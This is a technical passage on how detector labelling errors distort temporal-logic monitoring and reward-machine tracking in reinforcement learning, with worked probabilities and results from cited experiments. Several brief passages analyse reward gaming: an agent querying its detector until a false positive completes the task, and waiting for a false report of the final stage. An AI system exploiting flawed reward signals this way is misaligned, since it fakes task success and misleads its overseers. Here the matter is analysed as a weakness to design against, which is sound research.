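Suppose instead that $b$ truly happens at step 100, for one step, and $a$ never does. The formula comes out true with probability 0.56, but the real event accounts for only 0.13 of that, and an earlier false $b$ accounts for the rest. A successful episode is less likely to pass if the left-hand condition is positive, as in "hold the cube until the arm reaches the drawer", because the detector must then confirm the grip at each step. A fully successful 100-step episode passes with probability 0.17.

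A deadline shortens the period over which errors accumulate. For "$p$ within $d$ steps", $d$ replaces $T$ in the formulas, so a ten-step limit reduces the probability of false satisfaction from 0.63 to 0.096. The benefit shrinks when the rule applies again at every step. Under "whenever there is a request, a response follows within ten steps", a falsely detected request creates an obligation that nobody knows about. In 100 steps with no requests or responses, the detectors' errors produce a false violation with probability about 0.6.

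Ruchkin, Sokolsky and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Probabilistic Analysis of Temporal Properties Over Stochastic Detectors*, study a deadline of this kind for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline by sonar. Whenever the pipeline is out of view, it must come back into view within $d$ seconds, with $d$ between 5 and 30. Otherwise the monitor raises an alarm and a ship must collect the vehicle. A false alarm sends the ship out unnecessarily, while a missed alarm may leave the vehicle to surface near a busy port.

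A longer window makes the dangerous error more likely. With one reading per second, a vehicle that has lost the pipeline triggers the alarm only if the detector gives no false sighting in $d+1$ readings. At the rates used here, the alarm fails over one window with probability 0.06 when $d = 5$ and 0.27 when $d = 30$. Ruchkin and colleagues also let the detector output "not confident". Their monitor raises an alarm only when a violation is certain, so one "not confident" reading late in the window can suppress the alarm.

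Their method derives a monitor's error rates from labelled data on its detectors alone, before anyone has run the monitor. In simulation, the estimates were as accurate as those based on the monitor's own output, and more accurate when data were scarce. But they depended on correct assumptions about which errors are independent.

### Infinite runs

Over an infinite run, "always eventually $p$" requires $p$ to hold infinitely often, and "eventually always $p$" requires $p$ to hold at every step from some point on. If labelling errors occur independently at a constant nonzero rate, then with probability one they determine whether each formula is judged true, whatever the agent does.

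Suppose that $p$ never holds but the detector's false-positive rate is above zero. The expected number of false reports is then infinite, so if they are independent, infinitely many will almost surely occur, by the second Borel–Cantelli lemma. "Always eventually $p$" therefore comes out true. It also comes out true if $p$ does recur forever, since the detector catches infinitely many of the occurrences. "Eventually always $p$" comes out false in both cases, because even when $p$ holds forever, a detector with a true-positive rate below one misses it infinitely often.

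Voloshin and colleagues want a robot to walk between the office and the coffee room forever, but such a detector would count standing still as success. The labels would still differ between the two behaviours. If the robot visits the office on one step in 20, the detector reports "office" about 57 times per 1,000 steps, compared with 10 times if it never goes. A frequency count would easily separate the two, but the temporal operator depends only on whether reports keep coming.

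### A cut-off for each operator

Raising a classifier's cut-off lowers both its false-positive and its true-positive rate. Over a long horizon, a proposition under "eventually" or a hazard under "never" calls for a high cut-off, while a proposition that should hold under "always" calls for a low one.

The table illustrates this with a toy classifier whose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The mean score is 0 when $p$ is absent and 3.97 when it is present. A cut-off of 2.33 gives the usual true-positive rate of 0.95 and false-positive rate of 0.01. The last four columns are for 100 steps.

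| Cut-off | TPR | FPR | $Fp$: false satisfaction | $Fp$: one-step event missed | $Gp$: false violation | $Gp$: one-step lapse missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.634 | 0.05 | 0.994 | 0.01 |
| 3.72 | 0.60 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.40 | over 0.99999 | 0.0001 |
| 0.25 | 0.9999 | 0.40 | over 0.99999 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.40 |

The high cut-off nearly eliminates false satisfaction of $Fp$. It misses 40% of one-step events, but only 1% of events that last five steps. The same cut-off works very badly for $Gp$, because a single miss makes $Gp$ false. If $p$ occurs under both operators, the designer needs two cut-offs and in effect two propositions, which can disagree about the same step. The right cut-off also depends on the horizon, so one tuned on short episodes will be too low for "eventually" on long ones.

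Statistics alone cannot settle the cut-off for "never hazard". A high cut-off prevents false alarms but misses more brief hazards, so the designer has to decide which error is worse. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray simulated such a conflict in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021), using a car approaching a pavement that may hold a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. One "always" rule requires the car to stop beside a pedestrian, and another forbids it to stop there if there is no pedestrian. The car's controller acts on the labels, but the rules apply to what the car actually does.

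With higher recall and lower precision, the car was more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop when no pedestrian was there. Badithela and colleagues conclude that maximising either measure cannot satisfy all the requirements, and that favouring recall, the usual practice in safety-critical systems, is not always best.

Errors also compound in their example before the car has to stop. At the highest starting speed, the controller must read "pedestrian" or "object" nine times in a row, each with probability 0.8, and then "pedestrian" once, with probability 0.67. The product is about 0.09, although the paper gives 0.895.

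### Requiring several detections in a row

Another remedy is to accept $p$ only after $k$ consecutive reports, because isolated false positives rarely fall on adjacent steps. For $k=2$, the designer can write this as $F(p \wedge Xp)$. The table assumes independent errors and counts an event as caught only if $k$ consecutive reports occur during the event.

| Reports required | False satisfaction, $T=100$ | False satisfaction, $T=1{,}000$ | One-step event caught | Two-step event caught | Three-step event caught |
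|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.634 | 0.99996 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.9999 |
| 2 in a row | 0.010 | 0.094 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 3 in a row | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 |

This works so well only when the reports are adjacent. Ferguson and colleagues define a formula for "$p$ happens at least $n$ times", which with $n = 2$ requires two reports anywhere in the episode. That requirement also filters out some false positives, but the probability of two or more in 100 steps is still 0.26.

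For "always $p$", the filter registers a violation only after several consecutive steps in which $p$ is not detected. Requiring two such steps lowers the probability of a false violation over 100 steps from 0.994 to 0.21, and requiring three lowers it to about 0.012. However, the filter then misses real lapses that last fewer steps than required.

The filter adds states to the automaton, delays each detection by $k-1$ steps and discards every event shorter than $k$ steps. How much this matters depends on how long the proposition stays true. The language model that describes the propositions for Parac and Ardon's belief tracker sorts them into lasting ones, which hold until something changes them, and momentary ones, which hold only at the step of the event. "Drawer open" is lasting, so a two-step filter would still detect it. The pickups in MiniWorld are momentary, and the filter would remove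 them all. The coffee visit in the OfficeWorld episode also lasts one step, though the agent could learn to wait at the machine for a second step. Waiting would restore the reward but slightly change the task the agent learns.

Any such filter relies on an assumption about how long real events last. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) describes a monitor that uses assumptions the designer has declared about a run to reach more precise verdicts when inputs are imprecise or missing. A declared assumption can at least be checked, whereas a filter with $k=2$ leaves its assumption unstated and treats a real one-step hazard as noise.

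The filter also needs errors on neighbouring steps to be independent, and it loses most of its benefit when errors repeat. In OGBench-Scene, Parac and Ardon use a vision-language model to label every tenth frame and interpolate the labels in between. A mistake on one labelled frame can therefore spread to several neighbouring frames and pass a two-step or three-step filter.

### Consulting the detector less often

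A false positive can occur only when the system runs the detector. Running the same detector on 10 steps of a 100-step episode, instead of all 100, reduces the probability of falsely satisfying $Fp$ from 0.63 to 0.096. In MiniWorld, Parac and Ardon run their pickup detector only on steps where the agent takes the pickup action. This misses no pickups because objects can disappear only on those steps.

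Few propositions have such a clear cue. Hatanaka and colleagues instead train a second policy that decides at each step whether to query the detector, and they treat a step without a query as one in which nothing happened. In their simulations, this agent performed best even when unnecessary queries could make the task fail. However, the agent's training reward depends on the true labels, and they assume the detector recognises task-ending events with certainty. An agent trained on its own detector's labels could raise its reward by making extra queries until a false positive completed the task.

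## Errors in sequenced tasks: wrong transitions that the automaton remembers

In an ordered task, the tracker stores all its progress in one automaton state, so a wrong label that changes this state also changes the effect of every later label. Deterministic tracking computes each state from the previous one and never revisits earlier labels. As Li and colleagues point out, it also cannot represent uncertainty, whereas a belief over automaton states would.

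Suppose the agent in the Coffee task walks to the office without fetching coffee, so the true labels are $\{\}, \{\}, \{\}, \{o\}$. The classifier falsely reports coffee at the second step and is right at the other three. The tracked states are then $u_0, u_1, u_1, u_A$, while a machine given the true labels stays in $u_0$ throughout. The correct "office" label at the last step moves the tracked state from $u_1$ to $u_A$, so the machine accepts even though the agent never fetched coffee.

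### Which errors later labels can repair

The table lists the possible errors on the Coffee machine, assuming that the episode continues after each one.

| Error | True state | Tracked state | What brings the two together again |
|---|---|---|---|
| False "coffee" in an empty cell | $u_0$ | $u_1$ | A real visit to the coffee machine before any "office" report |
| Missed coffee | $u_1$ | $u_0$ | Another "coffee" report |
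| False "office" while carrying coffee | $u_1$ | $u_A$ | A real delivery, but the reward has already come |
| False "decoration" | $u_0$ or $u_1$ | $u_R$ | Only a real failure |
| Missed decoration | $u_R$ | $u_0$ or $u_1$ | Another "decoration" report |

Failing to detect the coffee does little harm because the agent can try again. In OfficeWorld, an agent next to a wall can stay in place by walking into it and get a second reading, which cuts the probability of a miss from about 0.05 to 0.0025.

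Some events happen only once. In MiniWorld-Pickup, an object disappears when the agent collects it, so a tracker that misses the pickup stays stuck at that stage. One task is to collect a red, a green and a blue box in that order, and the tracker must register both the colour and the shape at each pickup. Parac and Ardon report that their trained detector detects about 99% of pickups of each colour and 98.4% of box pickups. If those rates hold for each box and the errors are independent, the tracker registers all three stages in 92% of episodes in which the agent completes the task. If colour and shape misses at each pickup coincide as often as possible, the figure is 95%. The tracker would therefore get stuck in 5% to 8% of these episodes.

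That loss is too small to see in the results. Agents with deterministic tracking succeeded in 77% of episodes and agents with true labels in 75%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The policies failed about a quarter of the time even with perfect labels, which hides a loss of a few percentage points.

A violation can also be a one-time event. In Li and colleagues' driving task, the car has only a forward-facing camera, so it cannot see the traffic light when it reverses into the junction. If the tracker misses a red-light violation there, no later image reveals it.

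Wrong transitions into terminal states are the worst errors because these states have no outgoing transitions. If the agent spends 100 steps in empty cells, the Coffee machine wrongly accepts in 15% of episodes, wrongly rejects in 58%, and is still running in 27%. Rejection is more common because it takes one false "decoration" label, whereas acceptance takes both a false "coffee" and a false "office".

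### A Markov chain on pairs of states

To calculate how long errors last, one can follow the true state $u$ and the tracked state $\hat u$ together. The pair $(u, \hat u)$ moves to $(v, \hat v)$ with probability

$$\sum_{\sigma} p(\sigma \mid u, \hat u)\,\mathbf 1[\delta_u(u,\sigma)=v] \sum_{\hat\sigma} P(\hat\sigma \mid \sigma)\,\mathbf 1[\delta_u(\hat u,\hat\sigma)=\hat v] .$$

Here $p(\sigma \mid u, \hat u)$ is the probability that the true label is $\sigma$, $P(\hat\sigma \mid \sigma)$ is the classifier's error model, and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An exact version would also include the agent's position, since it affects which labels can occur next.

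This small example covers only the coffee stage and ignores the office and decoration detectors. It assumes that the agent is at a coffee machine on one step in 20, independently of other steps. The rows give the current pair and the columns give the next pair, with the true state first in each pair.

| | $(u_0,u_0)$ | $(u_0,u_1)$ | $(u_1,u_0)$ | $(u_1,u_1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(u_0,u_0)$ | 0.9405 | 0.0095 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |
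| $(u_0,u_1)$ | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| $(u_1,u_0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.943 | 0.057 |
| $(u_1,u_1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, for instance, a false advance requires that there is no coffee (probability 0.95) and that the labeller falsely reports it (0.01), and multiplying these gives 0.0095. When the chain leaves $(u_0,u_0)$, it goes to the correct pair 80% of the time. In 16% of cases the tracker moves ahead of the true machine, and in 4% it falls behind. Both errors disappear, after an average of 20 steps if the tracker is ahead and about 18 if it is behind. The tracked state is wrong with probability 0.08 after 20 steps and 0.004 after 100.

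Errors in this chain don't last because the agent keeps passing the coffee machine regardless of what the tracker has recorded. A trained agent chooses its actions based on the tracked state, so once that state is $u_1$ it stops looking for coffee and heads for the office. If it never visits the coffee machine by chance, the second row has a 1 in the column for $(u_0,u_1)$. The probability of a wrong state after 100 steps is then 0.16 instead of 0.004, and an agent in that wrong state needs only a correct "office" label to complete a false acceptance.

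The opposite error still corrects itself if the event can recur. When the tracker has missed the coffee, the agent keeps looking for coffee, which produces another report. The agent's policy therefore tends to preserve errors that put the tracker ahead of the agent's actual progress and repair errors that put it behind.

### When the automaton forgets an error

If two copies of an automaton are in different states and both read a label that takes them to the same state, they agree from then on. In the Coffee machine, the label $\{c\}$ does this for $u_0$ and $u_1$, since it moves a copy in $u_0$ to $u_1$ and leaves a copy in $u_1$ where it is.

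In automata theory, a synchronizing word is a sequence of inputs that takes the automaton to the same state from every starting state. *An Improved Algorithm for Finding the Shortest Synchronizing Words* (2022) describes their use in decoding compressed data, where such a word returns the decoder to the correct path after an error. *Secure Recovery Procedure for Manufacturing Systems using Synchronizing Automata* (2020) gives a pairwise definition, which requires that for every two states, some word takes both to the same state. This definition suits the paired chain because one pair that no word can take to the same state is enough to make some errors permanent.

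The states $u_A$ and $u_R$ in the Coffee machine are such a pair, and any machine with separate terminal states for success and failure has one too. Once the true machine is in one of these states and the tracker is in the other, the error is permanent. From any other pair of states, the two can still reach the same state if the episode continues, but only if the right events occur and the classifier reports them well enough. The agent may have no reason to cause those events.

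At the other extreme, some machines recover from an error at the next correct label. In a kitchen task from Li and colleagues, a robot must make sure that the dishes are washed, the stove is wiped and the rubbish is emptied before it leaves the house. Each proposition indicates whether a chore is done at the current step, and the automaton state records the set of chores currently done. Until the robot leaves, the current label therefore determines the state, regardless of the tracker's previous state.

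One of Parac and Ardon's GeoGrid tasks is a loop in which the agent must repeatedly visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in that order. Suppose a false report makes the tracker skip red. The agent then visits green and blue, while the true machine stays in the state that requires red. After blue, the tracker also requires red, so the two are in the same state again and the error has wasted one cycle. The tracker recovers because the true machine does not change state when events come out of order.

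Without such waiting, a loop can carry an error indefinitely. *Quantum Resetting Protocols Based on Synchronizing Words* (2025) notes that an automaton consisting only of cycles has no synchronizing word, because no two transitions lead into the same state. This could arise with the locks in OGBench-Scene, where pressing a button switches a lock between open and shut. An automaton that counted button presses would have two states and change state at each press. One falsely detected press would make its record wrong until another error corrected it. With a false-positive rate of 0.01 and no real presses, the record would be wrong after 100 steps with probability 0.43. Parac and Ardon avoid the problem by using the vision model to detect whether the drawer is unlocked, which is visible from the colour of the handle. A proposition about an event's lasting result is usually a better choice than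 one about the event itself, because a detector can check the result again.

### How much protection ordered stages give

If none of the stages really occurs, an ordered task is harder to satisfy falsely than a single "eventually". While the machine waits for a stage, only that stage's detector can advance it, so each step has the same probability $f$ of a false advance. If every advance takes a separate step, the probability of at least $k$ in $T$ steps is

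$$1-\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\binom{T}{j} f^{\,j}(1-f)^{T-j} .$$

| False reports needed | $T=10$ | $T=100$ | $T=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.096 | 0.634 | 0.99996 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.264 | 0.9995 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.079 | 0.997 |

With a false-positive rate of 0.01, a second stage reduces the risk over 100 steps from 0.63 to 0.26, and a third reduces it to 0.08. Over 1,000 steps, the extra stages make almost no difference.

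The table assumes that every stage needs a false report. An agent standing in the office gets a true "office" label, so a single false "coffee" is enough for false acceptance. Ignoring decorations, the probability of false acceptance over 100 steps is then 0.63, the same as for a one-stage task. It is also 0.63 if the agent stands at the coffee machine and waits for a false "office". With the decoration detector running, many episodes end in rejection first, but false acceptance is still more likely in the office or at the coffee machine (0.43) than in empty cells (0.15).

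Sequencing therefore protects against false acceptance only through the stages that the agent cannot easily perform. Parac and colleagues use an OfficeWorld task in which the agent must visit locations A, B, C and D in order. The agent can walk to A, B and C and then wait for a false report of D, so false acceptance needs only one false report, not four. Adding another easy stage would not change this. A stage that requires difficult physical work, such as putting a cube in a drawer, gives real protection as long as its detector has a low false-positive rate.

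There can also be fewer separate errors than stages. The machine for the four locations allows A and B to share a cell, and likewise C and D, so two labels can complete the whole task. If a detector tends to report both locations in such a pair together, two errors can complete all four stages.

Extra stages also make real successes easier to miss, as extra conjuncts do in a guard. If a task has five one-time stages and the true-positive rate is 0.95, the tracker registers all five with probability 0.77.

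### Exposure and added preconditions

A false report changes the tracked state only if one of the current state's outgoing guards depends on it. OfficeWorld has eight propositions, so at a false-positive rate of 0.01 the detectors produce about eight false reports in 100 steps. About two of these can affect the Coffee machine, which responds to "coffee" and "decoration" in $u_0$ and to "office" and "decoration" in $u_1$. A false "office" matters in $u_0$ only if "coffee" is reported at the same step, and false reports of the mail or of locations A to D never matter.

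The decoration proposition marks a prohibited event and can end the episode from either working state, so its detector's errors matter at every step, whereas errors on "coffee" alone stop mattering once the machine has left $u_0$.

A designer can use this to make the machine ignore an unreliable detector until its report is plausible. In OGBench-Scene, the robot must unlock the drawer before opening it, and the machines that Parac and Ardon generate can include this physical constraint even if the task description omits it. A false "drawer open" then has no effect while the machine is waiting for "drawer unlocked".

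The measured error rates suggest that requiring "unlocked" before "open" has a large benefit. The vision model falsely labels the drawer "open" on 33% of frames and "unlocked" on 1.4%. Suppose the drawer stays locked and shut for ten labelled frames, with independent errors. A machine that responds directly to "open" advances falsely with probability 0.98. If it requires "unlocked" on an earlier frame, the probability drops to 0.09. Once the robot has actually unlocked the drawer, each frame again has a 33% chance of a false "open" until the drawer opens.

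A precondition adds another chance of a missed advance. The risk is small for the drawer, since the lock stays open and the detector can read it on many frames, but it can be serious for a one-time event. If a machine requires "key collected" before it responds to "door opened", and the detector misses the key pickup, the machine will not respond to the door for the rest of the episode.

Parac and Ardon did not test preconditions separately. On OGBench-Scene, their full method had the extra states and the deterministic tracker did not, but the two also updated their states differently. Either difference could have produced the full method's advantage.

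### Experiments with label noise

In *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Nodari and Cerutti (2023) trained agents on perfect labels and then tested them on altered ones. The agents used Q-learning for reward machines, which learns a separate set of action values for each machine state. Each agent had a correct, hand-built reward machine, so any failure came from the labels.

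Both test environments have three rooms joined by a hallway, and the agent sees only the room it is in. In CookieWorld, pressing a button in one room makes a cookie appear in one of the other two, and the agent must find and eat it. In SymbolWorld, a symbol in the starting room, sometimes with an arrow, shows which symbol to reach and in which room. The correct symbol gives a reward of 1 and a wrong one gives −1.

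Nodari and Cerutti corrupted the label at each step with a probability called the noise level. To corrupt a label, they picked one of its propositions and replaced it with one drawn at random from the full list, or deleted it if the draw returned the same proposition. They tested ten agents per environment on 1,000 episodes of up to 500 steps. Without noise, every episode succeeded, taking an average of 35.8 steps in CookieWorld and 18.6 in SymbolWorld.

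| Noise level (%) | CookieWorld: success (%) | CookieWorld: steps to success | SymbolWorld: success (%) | SymbolWorld: steps to success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.3 | 36.0 | 99.9 | 18.6 |
| 5 | 92.0 | 36.5 | 99.4 | 18.9 |
| 10 | 84.2 | 37.2 | 99.3 | 19.1 |
| 30 | 61.4 | 41.4 | 96.6 | 20.5 |
| 50 | 45.2 | 45.0 | 92.9 | 22.4 |

The CookieWorld failures look like permanent errors. Every failed episode ran to the 500-step limit, while successful episodes averaged only 45 steps even at 50% noise. Most agents seem to have either succeeded quickly or got stuck, because if noise had only slowed them down, many would have finished late and raised that average.

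Most altered labels did no harm, as limited exposure would predict. At 1% noise, a 36-step CookieWorld episode contains about 0.36 altered labels, and 1.7% of episodes failed, so roughly one altered label in 20 caused a failure. The same calculation for SymbolWorld gives about one in 200, but that estimate is based on only about nine failures in 10,000 episodes.

SymbolWorld is vulnerable only when the agent first reads its instruction. If noise replaces the club symbol with a spade at that step, the tracker moves to the state for fetching a spade, and the agent goes to the wrong symbol even if every later label is correct. In all the SymbolWorld failures, the agent ended at a wrong symbol. Random noise rarely makes a harmful substitution at that step, so the high success rates are weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who can choose when to act. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based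 Reinforcement Learning* (Nodari, 2023) develops such attacks, including versions aimed at chosen events.

Li and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that reward-machine algorithms are brittle to label noise. The CookieWorld results support this interpretation much better than the SymbolWorld results do. The agents were also trained without noise, so the experiment does not show how well they could have adapted to it.

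In a bachelor's thesis at Groningen, Erdelez tests reward-machine algorithms in OfficeWorld by replacing detected events with random ones, but never alters an empty label. Most OfficeWorld cells are empty, so this choice of noise excludes the false reports that accumulate as an agent walks around.

The injected errors in Parac and Ardon's GeoGrid test include false positives, because they can also add a proposition to an empty label. The table compares the share of episodes in which deterministic tracking was never in a wrong state with the success rate of agents trained and tested at the same noise level.

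| Flip rate (%) | Six objects: state never wrong (%) | Six objects: success (%) | Avoiding triangles: state never wrong (%) | Avoiding triangles: success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85 | 84 | 89 | 82 |
| 2 | 54 | 55 | 63 | 70 |
| 5 | 25 | 16 | 36 | 42 |

The success rate stays close to the share of episodes without a tracking error, as expected if most wrong transitions were never repaired. At the two higher noise levels, agents avoiding triangles succeeded somewhat more often than that share, so some must have completed the task despite a wrong state. The match is only rough evidence that most wrong transitions went unrepaired, because the noise also affected the rewards in training and may have produced worse policies.

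## Tracking a probability distribution over automaton states

Deterministic tracking records the same state whether the coffee detector was almost certain or barely above its cut-off. A belief over automaton states preserves that difference by giving each state a probability. In Li and colleagues' design, one part of the agent computes the belief from the classifier's output, and the policy chooses actions using both the belief and the agent's observations. An agent that is 65% sure it has coffee can then act differently from one that is 99% sure.

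The benefit depends heavily on how the agent updates the belief. Independent belief updating uses only the classifier's label probabilities at each step, and in several experiments it did no better than deterministic tracking. A filter that also uses the classifier's error rates, and knowledge of which labels are likely in each state, did much better.

### Independent belief updating

At each step $t$, the classifier supplies a probability $q_t(\sigma)$ for every possible label $\sigma$. The new belief in a state $u'$ is

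$$b_t(u') = \sum_{u}\sum_{\sigma} b_{t-1}(u)\, q_t(\sigma)\, \mathbf 1[\delta_u(u,\sigma)=u'] .$$

Before the first label, $u_0$ has probability 1. At each step, for each pair of a previous state and a label $\sigma$, the agent multiplies its belief in the state by the label's probability, $q_t(\sigma)$. It then adds the product to its new belief in the state the machine would move to on that label. If the classifier gives a separate probability for each proposition, multiplying them gives $q_t(\sigma)$, provided the propositions are independent.

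Parac and colleagues work through the start of a Coffee episode, using coffee and office sensors with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99 and ignoring decorations. At step 0 neither sensor fires, so the probability is 0.0002 for coffee and 0.0001 for the office. The belief in $(u_0, u_1, u_A, u_R)$ becomes $(0.9998, 0.0002, 0, 0)$. The agent then steps onto the coffee machine and the coffee sensor fires, so the probability of coffee is 0.6513.

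| Previous state (belief) | Label (probability) | Next state | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ (0.9998) | $\{\}$ or $\{o\}$ (0.3487) | $u_0$ | 0.3486 |
| $u_0$ (0.9998) | $\{c\}$ (0.6512) | $u_1$ | 0.6511 |
| $u_0$ (0.9998) | $\{c,o\}$ (0.0001) | $u_A$ | 0.0001 |
| $u_1$ (0.0002) | $\{\}$ or $\{c\}$ (0.9999) | $u_1$ | 0.0002 |
| $u_1$ (0.0002) | $\{o\}$ or $\{c,o\}$ (0.0001) | $u_A$ | under 0.0001 |

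Adding up the last column for each next state gives $(0.3486, 0.6513, 0.0001, 0)$.

Suppose the agent now walks to the office and the sensors stay correct. The office report has only a 0.48 probability of being true, so the final belief is about $(0.35, 0.34, 0.31, 0)$. The agent has delivered the coffee and every report was right, yet $u_A$ is the least likely of the three states because the prior comes from the map. With a prior of 1/5 for each landmark, which matches this five-step episode, the probability of $u_A$ after the same reports is 0.92.

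Independent updating moves probability only along the machine's transitions. No transition leads from $u_1$ back to $u_0$ in the Coffee machine, and none leads out of $u_A$ or $u_R$. If a false report moves 0.3 of the probability to $u_A$, that 0.3 stays there for the rest of the episode, regardless of later labels.

### A filter that can reverse an earlier belief

Parac and Ardon start from the reported label $\hat\sigma$ and ask how probable that report would be in each state. For every pair of states they compute

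$$C(u,u',\hat\sigma) = \sum_{\sigma} P(\sigma\mid u)\,\mathbf 1[\delta_u(u,\sigma)=u']\,P(\hat\sigma\mid\sigma) .$$

Here $P(\sigma\mid u)$ is the prior probability that $\sigma$ is the true label when the machine is in $u$, and $P(\hat\sigma\mid\sigma)$ comes from the classifier's true-positive and false-positive rates. $C$ is therefore the probability, starting from $u$, that the machine moves to $u'$ and the classifier reports $\hat\sigma$. The new belief is

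$$b_t(u') = \frac{\sum_u b_{t-1}(u)\, C(u,u',\hat\sigma_t)}{\sum_{v}\sum_u b_{t-1}(u)\, C(u,v,\hat\sigma_t)} .$$

The denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1. This step, called normalisation, also lets later evidence reverse an earlier belief. If a report was unlikely in one state and likely in another, the first state loses probability to the second, even when no transition leads from the first to the second.

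This reversal requires a prior that differs between states. If $P(\sigma\mid u)$ is the same for every $u$, the report is equally probable in every state. The filter then gives the same result as independent updating with label probabilities computed from the same prior and error rates.

A drawer lock that stays open once the robot releases it illustrates the difference. The machine moves from $u_0$ to $u_1$ when "unlocked" holds. The prior probability of "unlocked" is 0.005 in $u_0$ and 1 in $u_1$, and the labelling function has a true-positive rate of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.01. For comparison, independent updating uses the $u_0$ label probabilities at every step.

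| Reports so far | Belief in $u_1$, independent updating | Belief in $u_1$, filter |
|---|---|---|
| "unlocked" | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| "unlocked", then nothing | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| "unlocked", then nothing twice | 0.32 | 0.001 |
| "unlocked" twice | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| "unlocked" three times | 0.69 | 0.9998 |

If the drawer were unlocked, the detector would report it again with probability 0.95, so a missing second report is strong evidence that the first was false. The filter is also more exposed to repeated errors, since two false reports in a row would make it assign probability 0.98 to the wrong state.

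### Red without a shape

The prior can also link propositions within one step, so in GeoGrid a false "red" can be detected because no shape is reported with it. The table shows Parac and Ardon's example, in which the task ends at a red object and all five detectors have a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. The agent is on an empty cell, and only the red detector fires.

| Possible true label | Prior | Probability of reporting only "red" | Product | Next state |
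|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty cell | 58/64 | $0.05 \times 0.95^4 = 0.0407$ | 0.0369 | $u_0$ |
| Green or blue object | 4/64 | $0.05 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.95^2 = 0.0005$ | 0.00003 | $u_0$ |
| Red object | 2/64 | $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.95^3 = 0.0772$ | 0.0024 | $u_A$ |

After normalisation, $u_0$ keeps 0.94 of the belief. Deterministic tracking would have moved to $u_A$ and ended the task. If the circle detector fires as well, the same calculation puts 0.84 on $u_A$. Independent updating with the red detector's own probability would put 0.37 on $u_A$ in both cases.

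Parac and Ardon show that a language model can write the required prior from a description of the environment. For each machine state and lasting proposition, the model answers whether the proposition is true when the machine enters that state and whether a single action can change it. These answers set the probability to 1, $1-\epsilon$, $\epsilon$ or 0, where $\epsilon$ is a small number chosen by the designer. Momentary propositions get $\epsilon$ in every state, and the model lists which of them can be true at the same time. The resulting prior matched an expert's in 119 of 120 runs, although the policy experiments used the expert's version.

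For GeoGrid, $\epsilon = 0.116$ reproduces the prior in the example, because $(0.116/0.884)^2 \approx 1/58$. The value need not be exact when labels are good. In the recorded GeoGrid episodes, the agent was on an object in about 16% of frames, while the prior implies 9%.

All the propositions in GeoGrid and MiniWorld-Pickup are momentary, so the prior is the same in every machine state. The filter can use the rarity of events and the fact that colours come with shapes, but it cannot use a later report to reverse an earlier belief. Of the three environments, only OGBench-Scene has lasting propositions, which make reversal possible.

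### The cost of summing over labels

Both updates sum over $2^n$ labels for $n$ propositions. OfficeWorld has 256 labels, but 20 propositions would give more than a million. The filter also needs a value of $C$ for each pair of states and each possible report. A four-state machine with eight propositions needs $4 \times 4 \times 256 = 4{,}096$ values, each a sum over up to 256 true labels. A program can compute these before the episode starts, since $C$ does not change, but with 20 propositions there are about $10^{12}$ pairs of true and reported labels.

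The agent can often leave out many of the terms. If the propositions are independent, it can ignore any that appear in no guard, so the Coffee machine needs only the eight labels over $c$, $o$ and $d$. Ignoring shape propositions would remove the filter's advantage in the red example, where no guard mentions a shape but the shape detectors reveal the error. The GeoGrid prior rules out 25 of the 32 labels, which leaves seven terms in each sum.

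### Results with vision-model labels

Parac and Ardon compared the update rules on four OGBench-Scene tasks. They trained five policies for each method on each task, using recorded robot data. The table shows the mean percentage of successful episodes.

| Task | Deterministic tracking | Independent updating | Filter | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and the window | 59 | 49 | 98 | 98 |
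| Close both, then lock both | 16 | 13 | 53 | 97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 84 | 84 | 87 | 86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 53 | 44 | 73 | 72 |

Independent updating did no better than deterministic tracking on any of the four tasks, so replacing a single state with a probability distribution did not help by itself. On the opening task, neither method improved on a policy that imitated the recorded behaviour, which succeeded 60% of the time. The filter matched the results obtained with true labels on three tasks.

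Only the filter's machines had the additional "unlocked" states, which may explain part of the filter's lead and plausibly much of its improvement on the opening task. At the trained classifier's measured error rates, a report of "window unlocked" raises a probability of 0.005 to about 0.32, while a report of "window open" raises it only to 0.006. Almost all the reliable evidence about the window therefore concerns its lock, and a machine without an "unlocked" state does not use that evidence.

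The closing task is the only one that requires the system to recognise a closed drawer and a closed window, which the vision model does badly. But label errors do not fully explain the drop from 97% to 53%. Those policies were trained with Implicit Q-Learning, an algorithm for learning from recorded data. When Parac and Ardon switched to another such algorithm, Flow Q-Learning, success on the closing task with the same label-based reward rose to 92%, while success on the two cube tasks fell to 61% and 47%.

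On GeoGrid and MiniWorld-Pickup, where the labels are accurate, all three update rules came within about five percentage points of the results with true labels.

### Results with injected errors

The GeoGrid test with randomly flipped labels is a cleaner comparison because all three methods used the same reward machines. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Flip rate (%) | Deterministic tracking | Independent updating | Filter |
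|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six objects | 0 | 98 | 91 | 99 |
| Six objects | 0.5 | 84 | 74 | 91 |
| Six objects | 2 | 55 | 0 | 79 |
| Six objects | 5 | 16 | 0 | 52 |
| Avoiding triangles | 0 | 95 | 96 | 94 |
| Avoiding triangles | 0.5 | 82 | 80 | 90 |
| Avoiding triangles | 2 | 70 | 75 | 85 |
| Avoiding triangles | 5 | 42 | 59 | 79 |

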